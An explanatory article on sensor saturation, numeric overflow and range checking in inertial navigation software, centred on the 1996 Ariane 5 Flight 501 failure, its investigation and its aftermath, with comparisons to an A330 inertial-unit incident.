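# Sensor saturation and range checking in flight software: the Ariane 5 failure and later inertial-unit incidents

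## What does an inertial unit send to a flight computer, and how can the number be wrong?

An inertial unit measures a vehicle's rotation with gyroscopes and its acceleration with accelerometers. Rockets, planetary landers and airliners carry one or more because they need no outside signal. Given a known starting point, a computer can add up the measured motion to work out the vehicle's position, speed and orientation. A separate flight control computer receives these results and commands the nozzles, thrusters or control surfaces.

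Every number an inertial unit sends to a flight computer is subject to limits. A gyroscope can measure rotation only up to a certain rate, and the largest value a 16-bit signed integer can hold is 32,767. Engineers write software checks to catch wrong values, but the checks can cause failures too, because one that is too strict discards good data. The best-known accident in this field is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a value inside the inertial units that grew too large for its storage format.

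### From rotation rate to attitude

Strapdown Associates' textbook *Strapdown Analytics* presents the basic calculation of inertial navigation as two integrations, first of acceleration over time to get velocity, then of velocity to get position. Accelerometers, usually three at right angles, supply the acceleration. They cannot sense gravity, only the other forces on the vehicle, so an accelerometer in a parked aircraft reads one g upwards. The navigation software has to add gravity from a mathematical model.

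An inertial unit has to track which way is down, and more generally which way each accelerometer points. This orientation is the vehicle's attitude. Older units held their accelerometers steady mechanically, on a platform inside motor-driven rings called gimbals. In a strapdown unit, the sensors are fixed to the vehicle and turn with it, and software calculates the attitude from the gyroscope readings. The ring laser gyroscope of the mid-1970s and cheaper computing made this practical, and by 2000, according to Strapdown Associates, the industry had almost completed the change. But strapdown gyroscopes are exposed to the vehicle's full rotation rate, from which the gimballed platform had shielded them.

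A gyroscope of this kind measures how fast the vehicle is turning. How far it has turned is a matter of addition. For rotation about a single axis the software computes

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + \omega_n\,\Delta t$$

where $\theta_n$ is the attitude angle at step $n$, $\omega_n$ is the rotation rate from the gyroscope and $\Delta t$ is the time between readings. In three dimensions the order of rotations matters, so the software keeps a matrix or a set of four numbers (a quaternion) instead of one angle. It is still a running total.

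Attitude, velocity and position are computed as running totals, so a brief sensor error can have a lasting effect. Suppose a gyroscope reads 10 degrees per second too high for half a second and then works perfectly again. The computed attitude stays 5 degrees off because later readings don't remove the error. The attitude error then causes errors in velocity and position. In an aircraft flying level, a 5-degree tilt error makes the software treat part of the wings' lift as a sideways acceleration of about 0.85 metres per second squared. After one minute, this produces a velocity error of about 50 metres per second and a position error of about 1.5 kilometres.

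Ordinary sensor noise also does this, but more slowly. In *An introduction to inertial navigation*, Woodman (2007) found that a small, cheap unit had an average position error of more than 150 metres after 60 seconds, mainly because gyroscope noise caused errors in the attitude. Airliner and rocket units are far more accurate, but their errors grow by the same arithmetic.

The running total also needs a starting value. While the vehicle stands still before departure, the software finds the vertical from the accelerometers and north from the Earth's rotation, a process called alignment.

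### From sensor to control surface

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011), on an Airbus A330 accident, describes how one model of airliner inertial unit processes and sends its data. Gyroscopes and accelerometers feed an electronics module, which converts their signals to digital values. An input/output module passes these values to a central processor, which corrects them, calculates attitude and velocity, compares some of the results with fixed limits and packs each result into a 32-bit message. The input/output module then sends the message over a data bus, the wiring that links the aircraft's computers. The unit sends about 60 inertial quantities this way, including pitch attitude 50 times a second, groundspeed 25 times and latitude five times. The A330 has three of these units, and each of its three primary flight control computers receives data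 from all of them.

Ariane 5 had a similar chain. A computer inside the strapdown unit calculated angles and velocities and sent them over a data bus to the on-board computer, which swivelled the engine nozzles through valves and hydraulic actuators.

The airliner unit also processes air data, including the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (too high a value means a stall). Nearly all air data values come from fresh measurements, so a corrupted reading does not affect the next one. An inertial value depends on the values before it, so an error can carry forward. When a unit on the A330 began to malfunction in October 2008, its air data kept returning to correct values between errors, while its inertial data drifted and did not recover.

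A measurement may change format more than once on its way to the flight computer. Processors often calculate in floating point, a format that stores a number as a set of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. A 64-bit floating-point number can be as large as about $10^{308}$. For storage or transmission, software often converts it to an integer with a fixed number of bits, where each step represents a fixed amount, such as a hundredth of a degree per second. Engineers choose the step size by weighing resolution against range. A signed 16-bit integer can hold values from -32,768 to 32,767.

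### Saturation, overflow and misreading

People often run together three different faults under the phrase "out of range". An invented example separates the first two.

A sensor saturates when the true motion exceeds what it can measure, and its output stays at its limit. For example, a gyroscope that can measure up to 250 degrees per second will output 250 when the vehicle spins at 300. If the unit sends rotation rate as a 16-bit integer in steps of 0.01, the processor converts 250 to 25,000, which fits, and the bus delivers it intact. Every stage after the sensor works correctly, but the flight control computer receives a rate that is 50 degrees per second too low. Each second at that speed adds another 50 degrees of error to the computed attitude.

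Now an engineer installs a gyroscope that can measure up to 500 degrees per second but leaves the software unchanged. When the vehicle spins at 400 degrees per second, the sensor measures the rate correctly. In the software's units of 0.01 degrees per second, however, that rate is 40,000, and a 16-bit signed integer can hold no more than 32,767. This is numeric overflow, which occurs when a value is too large for the number format used to store it. The new sensor avoids saturation at this rate, but the software still can't store the reading, so a wider sensor range does not by itself widen the system's range.

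In the third case, the sensor is within its limits and the number fits, but the receiver interprets the bits as the wrong quantity. On the A330, the faulty unit produced false angle-of-attack values of 50.625 degrees while the aircraft cruised at 37,000 feet with a true angle of about 2 degrees. The ATSB compared the bit patterns of altitude and angle-of-attack messages. In an altitude message, the two largest bits that make up 37,000 represent 32,768 and 4,096 feet. In an angle-of-attack message, bits in the same positions represent 45 and 5.625 degrees, which total 50.625. The remaining 136 feet fall in lower bits, which the flight recorder did not keep for angle of attack. The unit had probably labelled altitude data as angle of attack, but the investigators were not certain because later spikes repeated old values that no longer matched the altitude.

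The receiving computers in that case decoded the message as its label required, so the error was the sender's. On Ariane 5 the receiver made the error when the on-board computer interpreted a diagnostic bit pattern as flight data. A wider integer or a sensor with a larger range would not have helped in either case.

### Putting 40,000 into 16 bits

Converting the example's 64-bit floating-point value, 40,000.0, to a 16-bit signed integer causes an overflow, which can have more than one result.

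A **trap** raises an error instead of producing a converted value. Control then passes to the error-handling code, if the programmers wrote any. If they didn't, the program or part of it usually stops.

A **wrap** keeps only the low-order bits. In binary, 40,000 is 1001110001000000, which is exactly 16 bits long. In a signed integer, however, the leftmost bit marks a negative number, so the pattern stands for 40,000 minus 65,536, or -25,536. A vehicle turning right at 400 degrees per second would appear to be turning left at about 255 degrees per second.

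A **clamp** stores the nearest value that fits, 32,767. The rate comes out as 327.67 degrees per second. That is too low by 72, but at least the direction is right. (Programmers also call this a saturating conversion. It is a property of the software, and the sensor may be nowhere near its own limit.)

Which of these happens depends on the programming language, and sometimes on rather more than that.

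Ada, the language of the Ariane 5 inertial software, traps out-of-range conversions. The Ada Resource Association's *Type Conversions*, a chapter of the language's reference manual, requires the program to round the value to the nearest integer and then check it against the target's range. A failed check raises the exception Constraint_Error. The *Type Conversions* chapter of the 1983 manual already has this rule for numeric types.

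When C code converts a floating-point value to an integer, the fraction is dropped, and if the remaining whole number does not fit the integer type, the behaviour is undefined, so the compiler may produce anything (ISO/IEC, 2022, a working draft of the standard). Cuoq (2013), in *The overflow when converting from float to integer is undefined behavior*, tried converting $2^{31}$, the smallest positive whole number too large for a 32-bit signed integer. His old PowerPC Mac clamped the value. Dillon Pariente had earlier shown him code for a different target, apparently also a PowerPC, on which such conversions caused processor exceptions (traps). On an Intel machine, one short program made the same conversion twice and printed 2,147,483,647 the first time and -2,147,483,648 the second. The compiler had computed the first result in advance, while the second came from a processor instruction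 that returns the lowest integer on any overflow.

So a test on one computer is poor evidence about another, and even a change of optimisation setting can alter the result.

C has a separate rule for converting one integer type to a shorter one. If a program first converts 40,000.0 to a 32-bit integer, where it fits, and then converts that to a 16-bit signed integer, the standard lets the compiler maker decide the outcome. GCC, a widely used compiler, reduces the value modulo $2^{16}$ and raises no signal, so the result is -25,536. The secure-coding rules of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University require programmers to ensure that a value is representable in the new type before converting it. A floating-point value converted to a 16-bit signed integer must be strictly between -32,769 and 32,768, because C drops the fraction.

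Rust, a newer language, can clamp an out-of-range number, drop its high-order bits or halt, depending on the operation. According to the *Operator expressions* chapter of the Rust reference, converting a floating-point value to an integer with the keyword `as` changes a value beyond the integer's limits to the nearest limit, and "not a number" to 0. The official Rust examples date this behaviour to version 1.45. Using `as` to convert an integer to a smaller integer type discards the high-order bits instead. A program that converts 40,000.0 directly to a signed 16-bit integer therefore gets 32,767, while one that converts it to a 32-bit integer first gets -25,536. Integer arithmetic that overflows in a debug build halts with an error.

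None of the three ways of handling an overflow (trapping, clamping or wrapping) is always safe. A trap makes the fault impossible to overlook, but it may also stop vital code that had nothing to do with the bad number. A clamp keeps the program running on a value that looks exactly like a real reading at the limit. Wrapping is the hardest to defend in flight software, because the error can be enormous and the result always lies within the format's range. If the software tests the converted value against limits of plus and minus 30,000, a wrapped value of -25,536 passes. A value of 65,546 would wrap to 10 and pass almost any test. The software therefore has to check for overflow before the conversion.

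### Flags and checks

The simplest protection is a validity flag, a group of bits that the sending unit attaches to a value to show whether it may be used. Many airliners use a data bus standard called ARINC 429, whose 32-bit messages have 8 bits for the label, 2 for the source or destination, 19 for the value, 2 for the flag and 1 for a transmission error check. In the standard, the flag is called the sign/status matrix, and on the A330 it had four settings. "Normal operation" means the unit has detected no problem. "Failure warning" means it has detected a failure that makes the value unreliable. "No computed data" means it cannot compute a reliable value for some other reason. "Functional test" is used for tests on the ground and counts as invalid in the air.

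A status flag is reliable only if the unit sending it can detect its own faults. The A330 unit sent false angle-of-attack values marked as normal. They also passed the transmission check, because the unit calculated the check bit after the error occurred. For more protection, the receiver has to examine the values themselves.

A **range check** tests whether a value lies between fixed limits. The A330 units checked 28 of their outputs this way before transmission. If the computed groundspeed exceeded 1,000 knots, the unit clamped it to 1,000 and set the validity flag to failure warning. If airspeed was outside 0 to 450 knots, the unit sent zero with the same warning. The limits for angle of attack were -40 and +90 degrees, so the check would accept a false value of 50.625 degrees, although the A330's normal operating range is 1 to 10 degrees.

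A **plausibility check** is broader and tests a value against physics, its own recent history or other sensors. An airliner in steady cruise cannot go from 2 degrees of angle of attack to 50 between consecutive readings, and a check on the rate of change would catch the jump even though each value is possible on its own. Such a check relies on assumptions about how the vehicle can move that may be wrong for a new vehicle or an unusual flight.

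A **persistence time** is how long a condition must last before software acts on it. The A330's flight control computers compared the three angle-of-attack values 25 times a second. If one differed from the middle value by more than a set amount for longer than a second, the computers rejected the air data from that unit for the rest of the flight. The delay keeps the computers from rejecting a good unit's data because of brief noise, but it also means that an error lasting less than a second never triggers the rejection. Engineers also use the term for how long a flag stays set after software raises it, even if the condition that triggered it has ended.

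With three units aboard, software can use **median selection**, which takes the middle of the three values so that one wrong value cannot set the result. If the units give a pitch attitude of 2.1, 2.3 and 40 degrees, the median is 2.3, whereas the average would be 14.8. The A330's computers used the median for most of the quantities they took from the inertial units.

Median selection works as long as no more than one unit is wrong, but a **common-cause failure** disables several redundant units together. These failures often come from shared software. Three identical units measure nearly the same motion and run the same conversion on it, so a value that overflows in one will overflow in the others at almost the same moment. Ariane 5 had two inertial units with identical hardware and software, and both shut down for the same reason, as a third copy would have.

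## What happened on the first Ariane 5 flight?

The first Ariane 5, flight 501, took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996 carrying the four Cluster scientific satellites. CNES, the French space agency, managed the programme for the European Space Agency (ESA). The rocket flew normally for about half a minute, then swerved, broke up and exploded. Both of its inertial units had shut down within a twentieth of a second of each other, although neither had broken. Ariane engineers call these units SRIs, from the French for inertial reference system.

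### From ignition to 36 seconds

Times on an Ariane flight count from H0, when the main engine, Vulcain, ignites. On flight 501, H0 came at 09:33:59 local time, about an hour late because of poor visibility. According to ESA's *Flight 501 failure* (1996), a notice from two days after the launch, the two solid boosters ignited at H0 + 7.5 seconds and the rocket lifted off.

At 25.7 seconds the rocket reached a set speed and the guidance function came on, according to de Dalmau and Gigou's *Ariane-5*, published in ESA's Bulletin the following February. At 30 seconds it was 100 metres below its planned altitude and flying at Mach 0.53 instead of 0.56, but both figures were within specification. By 37 seconds it had climbed to 3,500 metres and was travelling at 857 kilometres per hour.

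After lift-off, each inertial unit was still running its alignment software, which finds the vertical and north before launch. The software was set to continue for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode at H0 - 3 seconds, so alignment would have ended at H0 + 47, almost 40 seconds after lift-off. This setting came from earlier Ariane rockets, where it let controllers restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. They used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it.

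Alignment software assumes that the vehicle is standing still at a known place, so it treats any movement the sensors register as sensor error and adjusts its error estimates. Once the rocket is flying, the movement is real and the estimates are meaningless. One value the software calculated was the horizontal bias, or BH, which indicated how precise the alignment was over time. BH depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed, so it grew far beyond what the programmers had expected as the rocket gained horizontal speed.

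The software converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. At about H0 + 36.7 seconds, the value no longer fit in 16 bits. The program was written in Ada, which traps such a conversion, and the processor raised an Operand Error. No code around the conversion handled the error. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's public report does not give the value of BH, and a more technical report had only restricted circulation.

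### From 36.7 to 39 seconds

The backup unit stopped at H0 + 36.7 seconds. The active unit, whose data the on-board computer was using, stopped about 0.05 seconds later. The computer was then supposed to switch to the backup, but the backup had stopped during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle.

As it failed, the active unit sent diagnostic information over the data bus. Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Inquiry Board, said in an interview for Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020) that the message included the place in the program where the error had occurred. The on-board computer read part of this information as flight data. In a hypothetical case, it would read a memory address of 10,800 as 108 degrees if the address arrived in a field meant for an angle in hundredths of a degree.

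The on-board computer wrongly calculated from the false data that the rocket was pointing far from its intended direction, so it commanded a large correction. The nozzles of both solid boosters swivelled to their limit, followed slightly later by the nozzle of the main engine. The rocket veered until its angle of attack, the angle between its long axis and the oncoming air, exceeded 20 degrees.

A launcher of this kind cannot fly partly sideways at that speed, and at about H0 + 39 seconds the aerodynamic loads tore the boosters from the main stage. When the links between them broke, they triggered the self-destruct system, which worked as designed, about 4 kilometres up and 1 kilometre from the launch pad.

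### No sensor saturated

The Ariane 5 failure was a numeric overflow in a 16-bit format. The gyroscopes and accelerometers were working within their limits, and the Inquiry Board described both inertial units as still healthy when they switched off. Sensors with a larger range would have produced the same BH and the same failure. Summaries of the accident can leave readers believing that the rocket accelerated too hard for its sensors, partly because of the word "saturation". De Dalmau and Gigou used that word in listing the design faults, but they applied it to the "capacity to represent a variable", meaning the 16-bit format.

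The Board, which had examined the code, described BH as an internal result of the alignment function, which had no purpose after lift-off. The nozzles moved in response to the diagnostic pattern, not to BH. Le Lann (1996), however, wrote in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* that the inertial units sent BH to the on-board computer, where it determined the nozzle commands. Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, was working from the Board's published report but contradicted it on this point.

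Because BH did not steer the rocket, the unit could have discarded it. Otherwise, any fix would have needed to deliver its correct value.

### The overflow did not destroy the rocket by itself

An overflow in an unneeded calculation led to the loss of the rocket because the specification required an inertial unit to shut down its processor after any exception. The unit first had to report the failure on the data bus and store the circumstances in non-volatile memory. The units followed the specification, and the Board judged that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal".

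O'Halloran also separated the error from the response to it. When BH exceeded the 16-bit range, the machine set an error flag, but he told Welcome to the Jungle that "this in itself did not cause the failure". Other software then read the flag, treated it as a sign of broken hardware and started the response the designers had planned for that case.

Stopping the processor and using the backup is the safer response to the fault the designers had in mind, a damaged circuit that may produce any output. On this flight, though, the hardware was sound, and the attitude and velocity calculations had been correct until the shutdown discarded them along with BH. The unit could not restart in flight because it tracked attitude by adding each change to the previous value. Once the processor lost that value, the unit had no practical way to work it out again in a moving rocket.

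De Dalmau and Gigou counted three design faults: running the alignment function after lift-off, the overflow, and shutting down the processor when it detected a malfunction. Removing any one of them would probably have let the flight continue. Without alignment there would have been no BH to convert, and if BH had fitted or been protected by a check, there would have been no trap. If the processor had kept running after the trap, it might still have supplied usable attitude data, although there is no simple answer to whether a faulty unit should keep sending data in general. The repairs that ESA announced in *Ariane 501* (1996) included switching off alignment after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detected a fault.

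The misread message made the rocket swerve within a couple of seconds, but the flight was already lost. With both units stopped, the on-board computer had no source of correct attitude, which O'Halloran described as "essentially flying blind". Without the swerve, the unguided rocket might have stayed intact a little longer, but it could not have delivered its satellites to orbit.

Le Lann traced the misreading to an unstated assumption that a failed unit would stop sending data. Engineers call a unit **fail-silent** if it stops sending data when it detects its own fault. The Ariane units stopped navigating but kept transmitting. Le Lann argued that the on-board computer should have had separate tasks for flying the rocket and handling error messages, so that it could not confuse the two. He also accepted that this would not have saved flight 501.

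### Why the second unit gave no protection

The backup was in hot standby. It was switched on, measuring the same motion and doing the same calculations as the active unit, so that it could take over at once.

A spare of this kind protects against random hardware faults, because a component breaking in one unit does not cause the same component to break in the other. If each unit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a fault during a flight (an invented figure), the chance of both failing would be one in a million. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent.

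The two inertial units on flight 501 failed from a common cause, because both ran the same software on the same rocket. The order in which they failed made little difference. If the active unit had failed first, the on-board computer could have switched to the backup, but the backup would have failed about a twentieth of a second later.

Le Lann drew from this the general rule that engineers should either prove that the units share no design fault or use units of different designs. Using different designs does not guarantee that a unit will keep working, however. A second manufacturer might have avoided this overflow by storing BH in 32 bits, but if its unit had also shut down on any exception, as the instruction required, some other harmless software error could still have stopped it.

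### Why Ariane 4 never met the fault

Ariane 4 used practically the same inertial unit, and its alignment software also ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off. It never failed this way because BH could not reach the limit in that time. Ariane 5 had a high initial acceleration and a different early trajectory, and its horizontal velocity built up five times faster than Ariane 4's.

On flight 501 the overflow came about 29 seconds after lift-off. Suppose that BH grew in proportion to horizontal velocity, and that this velocity rose steadily on both rockets. At a fifth of Ariane 5's rate, Ariane 4 would have needed nearly two and a half minutes to reach the same limit. When its alignment function stopped at 40 seconds, BH would have been little more than a quarter of the limit. Real rockets do not gain horizontal speed so evenly, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why a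 long run of successful Ariane 4 flights, in which the software never had to convert such a large value, gave no hint of the problem.

On Ariane 5, the margin ran out ten seconds before alignment was due to end. The rocket was flying slightly slower than planned. At the planned speed, the overflow would probably have happened a little sooner.

### What a clamp or a wrap would have done

Ada's trap was one of three possible outcomes of the conversion. The effects of the other two can only be inferred, but published code gives a good idea of the clamp. *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management* (palm123, 2020), an article on a French community website, reproduces a scanned page of Ada presented as the inertial unit's source code. The article is not an official publication, but the code agrees with the Board's statement that the programmers had protected comparable conversions in the same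 part of the code.

The page shows the treatment of a sister variable, the vertical bias or BV. The program divides BV by the size of one step and converts the result to a 32-bit integer, which has ample room. It then compares that integer with the limits of the 16-bit format:

- If it is above 32,767, the program stores 32,767.
- If it is below -32,768, the program stores the bit pattern for -32,768.
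- Otherwise, the program converts the integer to 16 bits.

This is a clamp. For BH, a single statement scales the value and converts it straight to 16 bits, with no comparison.

If the programmers had treated BH like BV, the stored value would have stayed at its upper limit (or its lower limit, if BH was negative) from about H0 + 36.7 seconds until alignment ended at H0 + 47. That value would have been wrong, but BH was already meaningless by then. The unit would have kept calculating attitude, and the rocket would probably have continued its flight.

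Letting BH wrap around would probably have done no harm either, because the wrong value would have gone unused. As BH rose past 32,767, the stored number would have jumped to -32,768 and started climbing again. In a quantity used to steer a rocket, such a jump could be disastrous, turning the nozzles as violently as the diagnostic message did.

Both inferences hold only if no other part of the unit used BH in flight, which fits the Board's account of the alignment function. BH was not the only unprotected variable, so clamping BH alone would have been enough only if the others had stayed within range for the last ten seconds of alignment.

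### How investigators established the cause

ESA and CNES appointed an independent board of nine under the French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. It began work on 13 June and reported on 19 July. The board had telemetry up to H0 + 42 seconds, radar tracks, and film and infrared recordings. The telemetry quickly narrowed the search for the cause because it showed normal flight up to H0 + 36 seconds, then the loss of the backup unit, the loss of the active unit and the extreme movement of the nozzles.

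The system sent detailed failure information to the ground only for the first unit to fail, which was the backup. For the active unit, investigators needed the hardware, which had fallen with the rest of the rocket over about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savannah.

Almost a hundred people, including firemen and legionnaires, worked on the recovery for several weeks, using helicopters and amphibious vehicles. According to de Dalmau and Gigou, the searchers gave priority to the inertial units and the on-board computers. They found both inertial units. Before stopping each unit's processor, the shutdown procedure had saved the circumstances of the failure in memory, and investigators could still read this record.

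O'Halloran and a colleague visited the company that had written the software, printed out the code and examined it. He compared the source code and the machine code with the flight telemetry. He used the diagnostic information to find where in the program the error had arisen, and the code there was consistent with an overflow.

Investigators also ran the inertial unit's software in a simulation using flight 501's actual trajectory, and it reproduced the chain of events up to the failure of the units. This evidence is strong because the memory readout, the code and the simulation all led to the same conversion. The evidence for what happened after the units stopped is the telemetry, which recorded the nozzles swinging to their limits. The Board considered the whole chain established "beyond reasonable doubt".

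The telemetry showed one other significant anomaly, a variation in the hydraulic pressure of the main engine nozzle's actuators that began at H0 + 22 seconds and repeated about ten times a second. The Board could not fully explain it but concluded that it was unrelated to the loss. De Dalmau and Gigou later said the likely cause was buffeting, in which the airflow shakes the rear of the rocket, and reported that tests had shown the effect would not grow out of control even in extreme cases.

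### The loss and rebuilding of Cluster

The four Cluster satellites were meant to fly in formation and study how the solar wind, the stream of particles from the Sun, interacts with the Earth's magnetic field. Scientists first proposed the mission in 1982, and Ariane 5's first test flight was to launch it for free. Recovery teams found most of the wreckage and sent it to ESA's technical centre at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, but none of the satellites could fly again. Le Lann estimated that the accident cost about 1.9 billion French francs, or 370 million US dollars, and delayed the Ariane 5 programme by a year.

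In July 1996 ESA decided to build one replacement, named Phoenix, largely from spare parts. A single satellite could not do the science, because Cluster needed four spacecraft at the corners of a tetrahedron to map the region in three dimensions. Rebuilding all four would cost much less than the first set, because the design and testing were complete, but another Ariane 5 launch was too expensive.

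According to ESA, the launch company Arianespace suggested a solution, Russian Soyuz rockets, on the morning of the committee meeting that was to decide the matter. The committee postponed its decision for four weeks so that engineers could study the idea. Two Soyuz launches turned out to cost less than 60 million European currency units (the predecessor of the euro).

ESA's *Cluster will fly again!* (1997) announced the agreement on 26 March 1997, though the agency's later history dates the approval to 3 April. The new mission, made up of Phoenix and three newly built satellites, was to cost 214 million units. ESA's *Cluster overview* records that the orbit required a new upper stage for the Soyuz, and that ESA insisted on two test flights of the stage before using it to launch the satellites. Both flights succeeded in early 2000.

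The first pair of satellites left Baikonur in Kazakhstan on 16 July 2000 and the second on 9 August. The mission lasted until 2024. The last of the four, Tango, re-entered the atmosphere on 1 September 2026, according to ESA's *Cluster’s encore for reentry science a success* (2026).

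## Why did reviews and tests miss the Ariane 5 fault, and what was its root cause?

Engineers had examined the conversion that later stopped both inertial units and knew it could in principle overflow, but they decided not to protect it. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board traced that decision and the others that kept the mistake hidden until launch. Computer scientists and engineers have mostly accepted the Board's facts but disagree about the root cause.

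### Seven variables at risk

The project had set a workload target of 80% for the inertial unit's computer, to keep some capacity in reserve. Each check uses processor time, so the engineers did not check every conversion. They analysed each operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables that could cause an Operand Error, the exception that ended flight 501. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH, the horizontal bias. Le Lann asked how anyone had arrived at 80% and what meeting the target was supposed to guarantee. The Board's public report does not explain the figure.

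The engineers left the three variables unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. A physical limit can justify omitting a check. A compass heading, for example, never exceeds 360 degrees, so a format that can hold 360 needs no protection. BH had no such limit because it rose with the rocket's horizontal velocity for as long as the alignment software ran. Its highest value therefore depended on the trajectory and on when the software stopped. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyze how the unprotected variables would behave.

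The project partners made this decision jointly, at several contractual levels. Their reasons were recorded in the project's extensive documentation but not in the source code, so outside reviewers had little chance of noticing them. The Board did not think anyone had hidden them deliberately.

Berry and Lefebvre (1996), in *Logiciels*, the written record of a talk by the French computer scientist Gérard Berry, find the trade-off odd. They argue that removing the useless alignment code altogether would have saved more processor time than leaving out a few checks. This is a fair point about Ariane 5, but on Ariane 4 the code was still useful in the last seconds before lift-off, so the engineers could not simply have deleted it there.

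Berry also said that CNES had asked for verification that this code could not overflow, and that the people responsible had verified everything except the line that caused the failure. The Board instead said that the analysis included BH but reached the wrong conclusion. In both accounts, the project could truthfully record that it had done an overflow analysis.

### A specification without a trajectory

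The partners also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the inertial unit's requirements and specification, so the unit's supplier worked from a document that did not show how quickly the new rocket would gain horizontal speed. The Board considered this omission even more important than the missing analysis of BH.

The unit's specification also did not list the operating limits that resulted from the supplier's implementation, such as the highest horizontal velocity at which BH would still fit into 16 bits. An engineer with both that limit and the trajectory could have found the conflict by comparing them. The Board wanted a declaration of such limits to be mandatory for every mission-critical device.

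The project kept the alignment function running after lift-off for "commonality", meaning that both rockets used the same software. The Board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless they had to. That caution is reasonable, because any change can introduce a new fault, and the unchanged code had already flown successfully. But those flights showed only that the code worked on similar flights, and BH had stayed far below its limit on all of them.

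### The unit and the trajectory never met in a test

Engineers qualified the flight control system in stages, from single pieces of equipment to the whole system. Each later stage was supposed to check what the previous one could not.

At the equipment stage, the supplier rigorously tested the inertial unit against environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but did not run it through an Ariane 5 countdown and flight. The supplier could have approximated these on the ground by mounting the unit on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and feeding in artificial accelerometer signals. The Board concluded that this test would have exposed the failure. The supplier did not perform it mainly because the specification did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory.

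The other good opportunity to catch the fault was at the Functional Simulation Facility, run by the prime contractor, which the Board calls the Industrial Architect. Engineers there simulated many complete flights in closed loop, meaning that the flight computer commanded the nozzles, a model calculated the rocket's response, and the simulation fed that motion back to the computer as sensor data. The flights covered the planned trajectory, variations in the rocket and the atmosphere, and equipment failures. Much of the equipment was real, but specially written software replaced the two inertial units. Engineers used a real unit only in some open-loop tests, which the Board understood to be simple checks of wiring and bus communication.

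The engineers could have included a real inertial unit in the test loop in two ways. Both would have required artificial accelerometer signals, because no test bench can reproduce a launcher's large accelerations in all three axes.

- **With a moving table.** The unit sits on a three-axis table that turns as the rocket would, so its ring laser gyroscopes measure real rotation. An electronic board supplies the accelerometer signals through a test connector. This is accurate, within the limits of how fast the table can move, but expensive.
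- **With electronics only.** The unit stays still, and simulated signals replace the outputs of both the gyroscopes and the accelerometers. This is cheaper, but the quality of the test depends on the quality of the simulation.

Either arrangement runs the unit's complete software, including the conversion of BH. The project recognised early on that having the units in the loop was important, and chose the cheaper method. In 1992 it reversed the decision and went over to simulated output. The Board recorded four reasons:

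- The units should already count as fully qualified at equipment level.
- The navigation software needed very precise measurements, and the facility's electronics could not generate test signals that were precise enough.
- Engineers can simulate a unit's failure modes only with a model, not with real equipment.
- The inertial unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility's simulation in steps of 6, which would complicate the electronics and might reduce precision further.

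The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought they missed the purpose of a system test, which is to find out whether the whole system works in its new application. It would have accepted a less precise simulation that included the real units, since analysis and computer simulation could demonstrate the precision of the guidance separately.

The size of the overflow supports the Board's view of the precision arguments. BH passed its limit about 29 seconds after lift-off, with roughly 10 seconds of alignment left. If BH grew steadily, it would have finished about a third above the limit. Test signals that were 20% too weak would therefore still have caused the overflow, only a few seconds later. A 6-millisecond step hardly matters for a quantity that builds up over half a minute. The precision arguments were good reasons not to measure guidance accuracy with this set-up,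 but they had little bearing on testing whether the software would keep running.

The first reason is the weakest because it relied on the supplier's tests of the real unit, which had left out the Ariane 5 trajectory. The simulation facility had the trajectory but not the real unit, so the unit first experienced that trajectory in flight, on 4 June 1996.

The reviews also missed the fault, although they involved all the major partners and some outside experts and, as the Board acknowledged, had dealt with thousands of potential problems. The reviewers did not fully analyse the limits of the inertial software, did not consider what alignment might do in flight, and did not realise that the tests could not reveal either problem. The Board called the review process a contributory factor in the failure.

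### The Board's diagnosis

The Board formally attributed the loss of guidance and attitude information to "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". It also found that the reviews and tests did not include adequate analysis of that system or of the complete flight control system.

The Board attributed these errors to a culture that addressed only random hardware failures. Software does not wear out or break in that way. Berry pointed out that a software error is there from the beginning, so a hundred rockets launched with the same program would all have failed at the same place.

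Ariane engineers had assumed that software was correct until someone showed it was faulty. The Board preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods have shown it is correct. The choice of assumption affects testing as well as design. If a unit's software is presumed correct, its successful flights on Ariane 4 look like sufficient qualification, and the 1992 decision looks like a sensible economy.

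### Would a written contract have prevented it?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, gave a narrower diagnosis, which they called a "reuse specification error". The project had reused software from Ariane 4 that depended on a limit the code did not state. They ruled out management as the cause because the project was carefully organised, and the Ada language because its exception mechanism could have caught the error. They also did not blame the programmers for leaving out the check, since an engineer who has proved that a condition cannot happen is entitled not to test for it.

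They proposed using contracts, which are conditions written into the program itself. A precondition states what must be true before a routine runs, and a postcondition states what the routine then guarantees. For this case, they proposed a conversion routine with the precondition that the horizontal bias must not exceed a named maximum. Meyer had designed Eiffel, a programming language that supports contracts directly, and his company sold it. Their answer to whether contracts would have prevented the crash was "probably yes".

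The engineers' conclusion was true for Ariane 4, but it was an untested assumption. The Board found no sign that their analysis had used any trajectory data, and it said that the designers had not fully understood what values BH might take after lift-off. This weakens one step in the elimination, where Jézéquel and Meyer assumed that a correct analysis for Ariane 4 had gone out of date.

The most detailed reply was *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* by Garlington (1997), a Lockheed Martin engineer who had worked on flight control software for the F-16 and F-22 fighters. Garlington followed the proposed contract through the project and asked what would have had to go right at each step.

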